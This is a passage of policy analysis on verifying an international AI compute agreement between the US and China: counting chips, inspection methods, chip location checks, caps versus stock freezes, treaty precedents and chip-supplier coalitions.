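Suppose China has a million H100-equivalents and declares 990,000. Scher and colleagues assume that each can sustain about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together, the 10,000 undeclared chips would perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 1.2 days. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days, and one of 100 would need about 117 days.

In a year, the 10,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for 300 runs at the cap or a single run 300 times as large. To rule out one forbidden run a year, the inventory could miss no more than about 32 of the million chips, an error of 0.003%. No estimate of China's stock is close to that accurate.

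The agreement's cap on training is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, comparable to what xAI, a single American developer, had at the end of 2025. A secret project with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.5% of the smuggled total, would exceed the cap within two days. It would still take a long time to outdo the best existing models unless it also had better algorithms, and Scher and colleagues rely on research restrictions to prevent those algorithmic improvements.

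The same percentage error in both countries' counts would also favour the United States, because it has more computing power. It has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the world total is about 20 million H100-equivalents, the figure ChinaTalk uses, a 1% undercount would miss about 144,000 in the United States, compared with 18,000 in China using ChinaTalk's figure for that country. China could reasonably demand a much more accurate count from the United States than it offers in return.

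### Which searches work at which size

Appendix D of the MIRI draft describes how to find the chips. Domestic authorities would do most of the searching, and foreign inspectors would check that they had not missed or hidden any chips. The table gives the appendix's ratings for the inspectors' task, which is the one that matters between rivals.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
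|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | 2 years |
| Deadline to register | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Year 2 |
| Sales records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Some use |
| Satellite images | Strong | Strong | Some use | – | – |
| Power use | Strong | Strong | – | – | – |
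| Interviews | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use |
| Whistleblowers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

Big sites are hard to hide. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and the substations and waste heat are visible from above. Outsiders can already estimate the capacity of individual Chinese sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants use enough electricity to disguise a data centre, so inspectors could visit those too. But a hundred H100s draw only 70 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office block or a factory.

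Inspectors would have to find small clusters by tracing chips from the seller. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach in general to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make AI chips, so their output is easier to trace, and better training methods are making it easier for scattered sites to work as one. A government could split 10,000 chips among a hundred ordinary buildings, with some loss of speed. Satellites would then help little, but inspectors could still tell from sales records that chips were missing.

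The rating for sales records looks too generous for small clusters. The appendix's separate table for domestic authorities rates the same records as only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 chips or fewer. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to do better than domestic authorities, since they might see only samples of the records. Nvidia also sells many chips through distributors, who sell to a large network of resellers, so its records often don't show the final owner. Records for smuggled chips may name a buyer who never had them.

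Interviewees would range from AI researchers to cooling technicians and hardware vendors. According to the appendix, interviews would be less useful to foreigners than to domestic authorities and would probably serve only as spot checks. Inspections work well for sites of most sizes, but inspectors first need other evidence of where to go.

The appendix's schedule, which allows two years to find the smallest clusters, makes more sense than the 120 days in Article V because its deadlines closely track the time that clusters of each size would need to reach the cap. For example, inspectors are supposed to find a cluster of 1,000 chips by day 10, two days before it could finish a forbidden run. The schedule works only if nobody starts early or links several clusters together. It would be better to keep 120 days as the legal deadline for owners to declare their chips and allow two years for the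 search.

Scher and colleagues expect the great majority of chips to be registered quickly, because most are in a few large data centres. That is reassuring about companies and universities, which have not arranged their chips to avoid inspectors, but a government that wanted to cheat would keep its secret chips among the minority that are hardest to find.

### Two nuclear inventories

Declaring weapons is a normal first step in arms control. Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships and tonnage, and under START I the two sides exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons. These weapons were large enough that the other side could mostly see them for itself. In other cases, inspectors had the harder task of reconstructing what a country had made in the past.

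South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It revealed the programme in 1993. The IAEA then had to judge whether the country had declared all of its highly enriched uranium. South Africa opened its sites and handed over years of operating records from its enrichment plants, and the inspectors found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

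Inspectors were unable to verify North Korea's plutonium inventory. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

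In both cases inspectors could use physical evidence. Plutonium and its waste carry traces of when they were separated, and the amount of fuel used in a reactor limits how much plutonium it can produce. A smuggled chip leaves no such evidence in the country that imported it. Inspectors could compare a Chinese factory's output with the wafers and memory it used, but for imports they would have only documents and witnesses. They would also have far more to count, since South Africa had six bombs and a few plants, while China has millions of chips spread among many owners. And South Africa was giving up its weapons, so it had good reason to prove that none were left. China would keep its chips and might want a hidden reserve in case the United States cheated.

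Chips do have one advantage over plutonium: each has a serial number, which makes it much easier to trace. An inspector who finds an Nvidia chip that isn't on the register knows the declaration is wrong, and Nvidia can say when it made the chip and who bought it.

### Location checks on exported chips

The United States could make the number of smuggled chips easier to estimate in future by having exported chips report their location. In the most promising method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The time between sending the message and receiving the reply limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow the chip's location to a country or region.

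The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department, within a year of the act's passage, to ensure that AI chips exported to or moved within foreign countries had a security mechanism that could reveal illegal diversion. In November 2026 Congress was negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill. Rehman, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), points out that the department could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic checks. Random inspections would be much better than scheduled ones because, as Rehman also notes, an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them.

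Nvidia's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could implement them, though Foster has nothing in writing.

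Researchers are moderately optimistic. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate delay-based checks as highly effective and believe that exporters or regulators could introduce them in about a year. They are mainly concerned that chips in crates or warehouses cannot respond to the checks. They would also have inspectors visit and confirm that the machines work, since the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly showed inspectors dummy machines. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours electronic checks backed by inspections. It predicts that they would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

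A chip that stops responding to location checks may be in China, in storage or broken, so an investigator has to find out which. The checks are also weaker against a government than against a smuggling ring. Scher and Thiergart explain that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can make it appear to be somewhere else, and that today's chips are probably not secure enough to stop a capable state from doing this. The hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips already in China would need a software update before they could be checked, and their owners could decline it.

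The checks do not cover Chinese-made chips. The bill applies to chips that companies export from the United States or move between or within other countries under American export rules, and an Ascend shipped from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre falls into neither group. Washington could ask Beijing to add similar features to Huawei's chips as part of a deal. But Huawei would design the hardware and issue the keys, so American inspectors would need to examine both before they could trust the results. For new Chinese chips, putting inspectors in the factories, as Article VI of the MIRI draft proposes, would be more reliable. For the Ascends already in use, the best record is Huawei's customer list, which Beijing would have to order the company to hand over.

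## Why a limit set during a US lead can look like permanent inferiority

Even if inspectors could count every chip, the United States and China would still have to agree on how many each may keep and what each may do with them. The United States has about eight times as much AI computing power as China, based on estimates from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk, and its best models are several months ahead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) assumes that China will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and so looks for ways to put pressure on China. Whether a deal would keep China permanently in second place depends on what it limits.

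### Caps, freezes and ratios

An equal training cap lets both countries do runs up to the same size. The MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is so low that having more chips would hardly help anyone train a better model. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, China's estimated 1.8 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine minutes if someone could link them all, and America's roughly 14 million could do it in just over a minute. The United States would therefore give up much more training capacity than China under the cap.

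The United States would keep its better models, because owners could go on using models already trained above the cap, and the best of these are American. Chinese companies currently catch up within months by training new models. The cap would forbid the largest training runs, and inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, so Chinese companies could not legally make up the difference with better algorithms either. The US lead of four to eight months could therefore last as long as the agreement.

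The United States would also have more chips to run its models on. If one copy of a model needs eight H100s, China could run about 225,000 copies at once and the United States about 1.8 million. Eight times as many copies can do roughly eight times as much work, which matters a great deal if the models write software, search for security flaws or plan military operations, but little if people mostly use them to draft emails.

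China could reduce this disadvantage by getting more chips, since the MIRI draft tracks new chips but does not cap a country's total. A stock freeze would prevent that. On its own, a freeze would also not limit the size of training runs, so the United States could keep training bigger models than China could. If the freeze counted chips rather than H100-equivalents, each side could replace old chips with faster ones, which would favour the country with the better chip designers.

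Governments can agree on a ratio between their chip stocks, whereas a freeze keeps whatever ratio exists on the chosen date. If negotiators started with a US lead of 10 to 1 and settled on 5 to 3, the United States would first have to give up 83% of its chips, or China would have to increase its stock sixfold, or they would have to meet somewhere in between.

### How long catching up would take

Suppose the United States has ten times as many H100-equivalents as China, and its stock doubles every year while China's triples. These growth rates are illustrative, and whether China could sustain a rate close to tripling depends on its chip production and imports. If China's starting stock is 1, the American stock after *t* years is 10 × 2ᵗ and the Chinese stock is 3ᵗ. They are equal when 1.5ᵗ = 10, so *t* = ln(10)/ln(1.5), or about 5.7 years.

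| Year | US stock | Chinese stock | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 40 | 9 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 80 | 27 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 4 | 160 | 81 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 320 | 243 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 6 | 640 | 729 | 0.9 to 1 |

The ratio shrinks from the start, but the absolute gap keeps growing until the middle of the fifth year. A Chinese planner could see steady progress in this table, while an American planner could see a growing surplus of chips.

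The growth rates matter more than the starting point. If the American lead began at 8 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, China would still need 5.1 years to catch up. Starting from 10 to 1, it would need 24 years if its stock grew by a factor of 2.2 a year instead of 3. If both stocks doubled each year, China would never catch up, and if China's grew by a factor of only 1.8, the American lead would widen to about 17 to 1 after five years.

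A freeze in year 0 would hold the ratio at 10 to 1. A Chinese government that believed the table would see this as giving up the parity it would otherwise reach in less than six years. A government that expected both stocks to double would lose nothing in relative terms and would save the cost of the additional chips. If it expected to fall further behind, the freeze would prevent that.

China's objection to a freeze therefore depends on how fast it expects to grow and how soon it expects superintelligence. If an American company were going to build a superintelligence in year 2, China would have less than a quarter of America's chips and would lose the race, so it would have done better to accept the freeze at 10 to 1. The table is a good reason to refuse only if China can grow much faster than the United States and still has five or six years to do so.

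### The Chinese argument

Chinese critics of a slowdown rarely distinguish between these limits. They mainly object that the leader is proposing them. *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), an essay by Li Yuhua on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares the American proposals to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history at which the host's adviser plotted to kill the guest. In Li's view, China can join a slowdown that preserves the American lead, or refuse and be blamed for rejecting global AI safety. Li expects that model tests, monitoring of computing power and third-party verification would turn American industry standards into international rules and directly limit China's room to catch up.

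*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who told the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead will "want everyone else to slow down". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) repeats an American analyst's question about whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competitive landscape to protect its position, and adds that Anthropic had expressed only a vague willingness to slow down too. The argument that a limit would make China's inferiority permanent comes mainly from scholars and the press, since the foreign ministry's reply in September 2026 was about fearmongering, not unequal limits. But *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) says Beijing wants "an equal seat" where standards are set, which suggests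 that status matters to officials too.

Americans have given these critics plenty of evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) summarised the plan's international step as cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends a slowdown by the United States alone, partly because it would slow China down as well.

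The best version of the Chinese argument is that a stock freeze would be unfair even if every American who proposed it cared only about preventing human extinction. China has fewer chips partly because the United States has refused to sell them since 2022. Anthropic itself credits the American lead partly to export controls, and says that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but too little computing power. By signing a stock freeze, China would make permanent a shortage that Washington helped create and that a later president could end.

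The argument about permanent inferiority is much weaker against the MIRI draft, which would open up chip sales and reduce the value of America's extra chips for training. China would still have worse models, fewer chips to run them on and little hope of improving its own chip designs. But in several ways it would be better off than it is under export controls, and the Chinese critics have not explained why they would prefer the status quo to such a deal.

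Beijing may also change its mind. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) interpret its rejection of a slowdown as partly a fear of American containment. They expect this opposition might soften if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If Beijing thought superintelligence might kill everyone, it would have less reason to care about being second.

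### The American argument

Many Americans think that a limit would favour China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants arms control for AI because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. They also expect that China would cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes President Trump as wanting to keep "leading China in AI".

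An equal cap would also waste money that American companies have already spent. OpenAI's Stargate project alone planned $500 billion of data centres over four years, much of it for training ever larger models. Under the MIRI cap, the owners could still run existing models there, but the extra capacity would give them no advantage in training. Someone who trusts the United States with superintelligence and expects it to get there first would mind losing the lead far more than losing the money.

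Americans complain that a limit would give up their lead, and Chinese critics complain that it would make the lead permanent. A cap with no freeze could do both, by ending the lead in training while preserving the lead in finished models. But the two sides disagree about a pure stock freeze because each compares it with a race it expects to do well in. If both governments believed the table above, Washington would want to freeze early and Beijing would want to wait. If both believed that the American lead would grow, they would swap positions.

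The essay *America First* points out that the United States needs to coordinate with China only if China might otherwise overtake it. This complicates a deal, because the United States would most want China to sign when China had the most to lose by signing. No freeze can look good to both governments unless they care about something besides which of them is ahead, such as saving money or avoiding extinction.

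### Five, five and three

The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty, which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed in 1922. All five wanted to avoid paying for another naval race. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 capital ships, half of them unfinished, if Britain and Japan made similar cuts. He proposed to base the limits on existing strength, much as a stock freeze would. The treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3.

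Japanese naval experts had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, which they thought would be enough to defend their own waters, but Japan got 60%. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, accepted because the United States had far more industry and would have pulled further ahead without a treaty. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in most of their western Pacific territories, which made it harder for either to attack Japan.

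The ratio became a grievance in Japan anyway. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, an American codebreaker, revealed that he and his colleagues had read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates how far they could give way. At a later conference, held in London in 1930, Japan won parity in submarines and about 70% in destroyers and light cruisers, but a nationalist still shot the prime minister who had accepted the terms. In 1934 Japan demanded parity in the fleet as a whole, and the United States and Britain refused. That December Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty that set the ratio ended in 1936.

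The ratio was only one cause of this. By 1934 the Japanese army had seized Manchuria, Japan was leaving the League of Nations, and officers who had always hated the treaty were gaining control of the navy. The ratio gave those officers an easy grievance. But Japan's 60% was far more generous than the 12% or so that China would get from a freeze at today's estimated levels, and Japan had good reason to think it would do worse in an unrestricted race.

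The Washington Naval Treaty held down the number of battleships for almost 15 years. The navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not how many each navy could build. Countries under a training cap might similarly compete in how many copies of their models they could run. Japan's departure from the treaty was slow and easy to see because a battleship takes years to build, but a country that left an AI agreement would already have its chips installed and could start a forbidden training run the same day.

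### Haves and have-nots

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is more unequal than the naval treaty and has lasted much longer. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because only they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons. In exchange, they are promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

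Almost every country has accepted this, though many had no plans to build a bomb and some relied on American or Soviet protection. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and tested its first nuclear device in 1974. China, which had tested in 1964, also denounced the treaty at first, calling it an attempt by the superpowers to protect their monopoly. It joined only in 1992, as one of the five countries allowed to have the weapons, so it has both opposed this kind of bargain and benefited from it.

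Members originally agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 25 years. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for further promises about disarmament, and so gave up their best opportunity to demand more. All five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that a promise to correct an inequality later is worth little once the agreement no longer needs renewing.

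The treaty's cut-off date had already passed when it opened for signature in 1968, so nobody could rush to test a bomb before the deadline. If governments announced a future date for a stock freeze, both countries would buy as many chips as they could before it arrived. Governments could choose a past date instead, but they would then have to decide what to do with the chips that companies had bought since.

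### What fairer terms would cost the United States

The MIRI draft already gives China an equal veto, which does not require the United States to give up any chips. The veto would weaken enforcement, because China could block inspections of its own sites. It is also less valuable to China than it looks, because Beijing could use it to block changes to the terms but not to obtain them. If the terms begin with an American lead, a veto on both sides will tend to preserve that lead.

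Full parity in chips would address the inequality directly, but by the estimates above, China would need about 12.6 million more H100-equivalents to match the current US stock. At 2025 prices, that many H100s would cost roughly $390 billion. China could pay for them, but the United States would be strengthening a rival that might leave the agreement the next year. Scrapping American chips until the two countries were equal would destroy about seven eighths of the US stock, and no president is likely to propose that.

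A more plausible arrangement is to freeze the American stock and give China room to catch up. At the growth rate in the example, China would reach a 5:3 ratio in about 20 months and parity in 2.1 years. The United States would keep its existing chips but could not add more. Its main loss would be its large lead in chips, which would help it win a race if the agreement collapsed. To limit that risk, the parties could let China add chips in yearly instalments, each conditional on successful inspections. China might accept this if passing inspections automatically released the next instalment, but not if Washington could add new conditions every year.

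The United States could also share its models, or the medicines and other benefits that come from them. This would make up for the inequality in finished models, which extra chips would not. Access over a network would be cheap to provide, but it would give Chinese companies more opportunities for distillation, and China would find it hard to rely on. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its newest models, and because the company could not easily separate those users from the rest, it disabled the models for everyone, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Giving China copies of the model weights would solve this problem, since Washington could not take them back. But it would hand over most of what remained of the American lead, and China could remove the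 safeguards.

The last remedy is an expiry date, which the MIRI draft lacks. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until the danger has passed, and suggest conditions for lifting them, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals their developers intend) and strong controls on misuse. These conditions make sense for safety, but they could take decades to meet, and either government could dispute whether the other's scientists had met them. If the whole agreement expired on a fixed date, China would know that its inferiority was temporary. The United States would have to accept that the race might resume on that date, even if no one had learned to build superintelligence safely.

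It would be better to put the expiry date only on the ratio. The training cap would continue until both governments agreed it was safe to lift, while the limits on chip stocks would lapse every five years unless both governments negotiated new ones. China would get a regular chance to demand a larger share, and the United States would have to keep offering enough to make renewal worthwhile. But both would be tempted to expand their chip factories before each negotiation so they could threaten to build faster if the talks failed.

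## Coalitions of the states that supply chips

Unlike a verified deal, a supplier coalition can begin without China's signature. The countries that make AI chips, the memory they use, and the machines needed to manufacture them would agree on rules among themselves and sell only to countries that accept the same rules. China could then join on the coalition's terms or try to build advanced AI without foreign suppliers.

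### What suppliers would withhold and offer

A coalition of chip-supplying states would need to include at least the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). TSMC fabricates 90% of advanced AI chips. Germany and Britain also hold important intellectual property or make important inputs.

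China needs suppliers at every stage of production to make its own advanced chips, so a single supplier can do a lot of damage by refusing to sell. If the Dutch withhold EUV machines, for example, Chinese factories suffer even if everyone else sells freely. But China needs only one willing seller to buy finished chips. Because American companies design most AI chips, the United States is the natural leader of a coalition and also the member best placed to ruin it by selling to China.

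Besides hardware, O'Keefe would have members restrict the weights of models that pose a large risk and large amounts of cloud computing, which outsiders could otherwise rent instead of buying chips. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a treaty's members could also stop outsiders from using their AI models over the internet. If governments could not track new chips or prevent smuggling, it proposes banning the production of AI chips altogether.

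Countries that accepted the rules would get a share of the benefits. O'Keefe's suggestions include subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, and cash. The recipients would have a large say in what they got. But O'Keefe warns against giving a country anything, such as chips or model weights, that it could keep after breaking the agreement. This worry has a nuclear precedent, since India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research.

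China would have less access to computing power if it stayed outside the coalition. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, about half of the AI computing power in China came from legal imports and smuggling. A coalition that stopped both would end that supply, and restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory would slow the growth of China's own chip production. The coalition could also cut off the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. Losing that access would hurt sooner, because a data centre can lock out a customer immediately, while chips already in China would keep working for years.

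The chips already installed in China are the main limit on what a coalition can do. Linked together, they could reach the MIRI draft's training cap within minutes, so an embargo might keep China behind the coalition but could not hold it to a cap that low. If the coalition aims to stop everyone from building superintelligence, it has to make China want to join.

### Chips for Peace, the entente and A Narrow Path

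Members of O'Keefe's proposed coalition would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from undercutting those efforts. A central organisation would publish safety standards, and each member country would write them into its own law. International experts and other members would check compliance, and a country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and losing access to advanced chips and models.

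O'Keefe would model export controls on COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their Cold War embargo on communist countries. O'Keefe would add procedures to restrain powerful members, in practice the United States, from acting alone. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement would start with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity, then add random audits of who holds the chips.

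O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join. If China built an independent chip industry, he writes, the plan would be "seriously weakened" unless China was admitted. This is a fair concession, but the coalition has most to offer China while China still depends on foreign chips, and its members would feel most pressure to admit China once that offer had lost much of its value. Brussels Report says Reuters found in December 2025 that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine, so the members may not have long to decide.

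The "entente" strategy in Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is more confrontational. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries. Eventually its isolated adversaries would be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world", which is to give up competing with the democracies in order to receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. The passage doesn't name China, but no other rival has an AI industry that could compete.

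The democracies in the entente would accept no limit on their own AI, so it is not a compute regime. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente virtually guarantees a race in which both sides cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race because everyone loses if either side builds an AI that nobody can control. He wants the United States and China each to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, then jointly press other countries to do the same.

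Amodei and Tegmark disagree mainly about which danger is worse. Amodei finds "AI-powered authoritarianism" too terrible to contemplate, in a passage that North (2025) quotes and criticizes. Tegmark thinks developers will probably build human-level AI before they know how to control it. If Tegmark is right, even complete success for the entente would not prevent a catastrophe, because the democracies would build the uncontrollable AI themselves.

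In late 2026, Amodei moved partway towards Tegmark's position by calling for a slowdown and for cooperation with China on safety, but he has not softened his stance on chips. In January 2026, he compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Brussels Report.

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, published the three-phase plan *A Narrow Path* in 2024. In the first phase, countries pass laws and set up institutions that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they create international institutions to stop rivalry between states or a rogue developer from destroying those controls. In the third, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control. Unlike the entente, which needs China to concede, the plan needs China as a partner because it calls for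 a response that is "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed".

The order of the phases differs from Miotti's 2023 treaty draft, which began with an international agreement. Starting with national laws lets willing countries act at once. But the first phase cannot prevent superintelligence everywhere unless China passes such laws too. If it didn't, Chinese companies could catch up within months, and the coalition would have to negotiate the second phase while its lead shrank.

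### How far real coalitions have gone

The most effective cooperation so far has been on chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China since 2019. The American controls of October 2022 also covered some foreign products made with American technology, which drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, which are a generation older than EUV.

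The states that supply chips each set their own rules, which overlap, and no joint body decides on licences. The nearest thing to a formal coalition is Pax Silica, an American-led group that covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* reported that it began in December 2025 with six partners: Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom. Supporters see it as a diplomatic achievement in its own right. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates that Israel and Qatar formally joined within 48 hours of each other in January.

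Ten governments, including only three of the five essential suppliers, signed the group's San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

| Supplier | What it controls | Main restriction on sales to China | Signed in November 2026 |
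|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, some chipmaking machines | Licences for AI chips and equipment since 2022 | Yes |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of most advanced AI chips | Licences for sales to Huawei and SMIC since 2025 | No |
| Netherlands | All EUV machines | No EUV machines since 2019, licences for advanced DUV machines since 2023 | No |
| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | Licences for 23 types of equipment since 2023 | Yes |
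| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory | American rules on HBM since December 2024 | Yes |

The declaration commits its signatories to treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared effort, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The plans include a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, which could help curb smuggling. In *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times asks how the members will fund and monitor these plans.

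*Pax Silica*, a critique by the Washington think tank CEPA, points out that Canada and the European Union are also absent, and that neither Singapore nor Israel controls a significant chokepoint. A group that wanted to limit China's computing power would have done better to recruit the Dutch first. But the Pax Silica group aims to protect its members' access to AI technology. Turning it into something like Chips for Peace would mean asking those members to limit their own AI, a much bigger request.

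### Lost sales, repairs and retaliation

Countries that supply chips or chipmaking equipment lose sales when they join an embargo. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's revenue in 2024, so the Netherlands has far more to lose than a country whose companies sell little to China. Trade pressure also weakened COCOM's embargo on China, which in the 1950s was stricter than its embargo on the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade.

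Defenders of a coalition answer that it could replace some of the lost market. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can match China's scale only through a coalition. If the allies agreed on security standards that excluded Chinese products from parts of the market, their own companies would have enough customers to justify new investment. This might work for network equipment or sensors, but it would help ASML less, because ASML has no Chinese competitor to exclude from the EUV market.

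Export controls also leave a gap for machines already in China. These machines need repairs and spare parts for years after delivery, so a supplier can keep a Chinese factory running without selling it new machines. The United States tries to prevent this with end-use controls, which restrict even ordinary parts bound for an advanced chip factory, and with limits on what American citizens may do there. The Cairo Review reports that Japan and the Netherlands still resist both kinds of rule. A Dutch or Japanese engineer may therefore be free to do work that an American engineer may not. Withdrawing service would hurt China more quickly than another ban on new machines, so Beijing would probably retaliate.

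China can exert pressure most easily through its control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In *The China Chokepoints Nobody's Watching*, an episode of the Trivium China Podcast, analysts explain that export licensing also lets Beijing monitor how foreign supply chains fit together and where pressure would hurt. China has also shelved, but not abandoned, a rule that could restrict products with Chinese content anywhere in the world. According to another episode of the podcast, Beijing increasingly penalises American companies for complying with American law.

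Small allies are more exposed to Chinese pressure than the United States is. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips and the dispute was not about AI, but it shows how quickly a European government can come under pressure from its own industries. A coalition would need a way to compensate members that China singled out. Neither O'Keefe's nor Amodei's proposal provides one, though O'Keefe's benefit-sharing fund could perhaps do this.

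### Washington's changes of course

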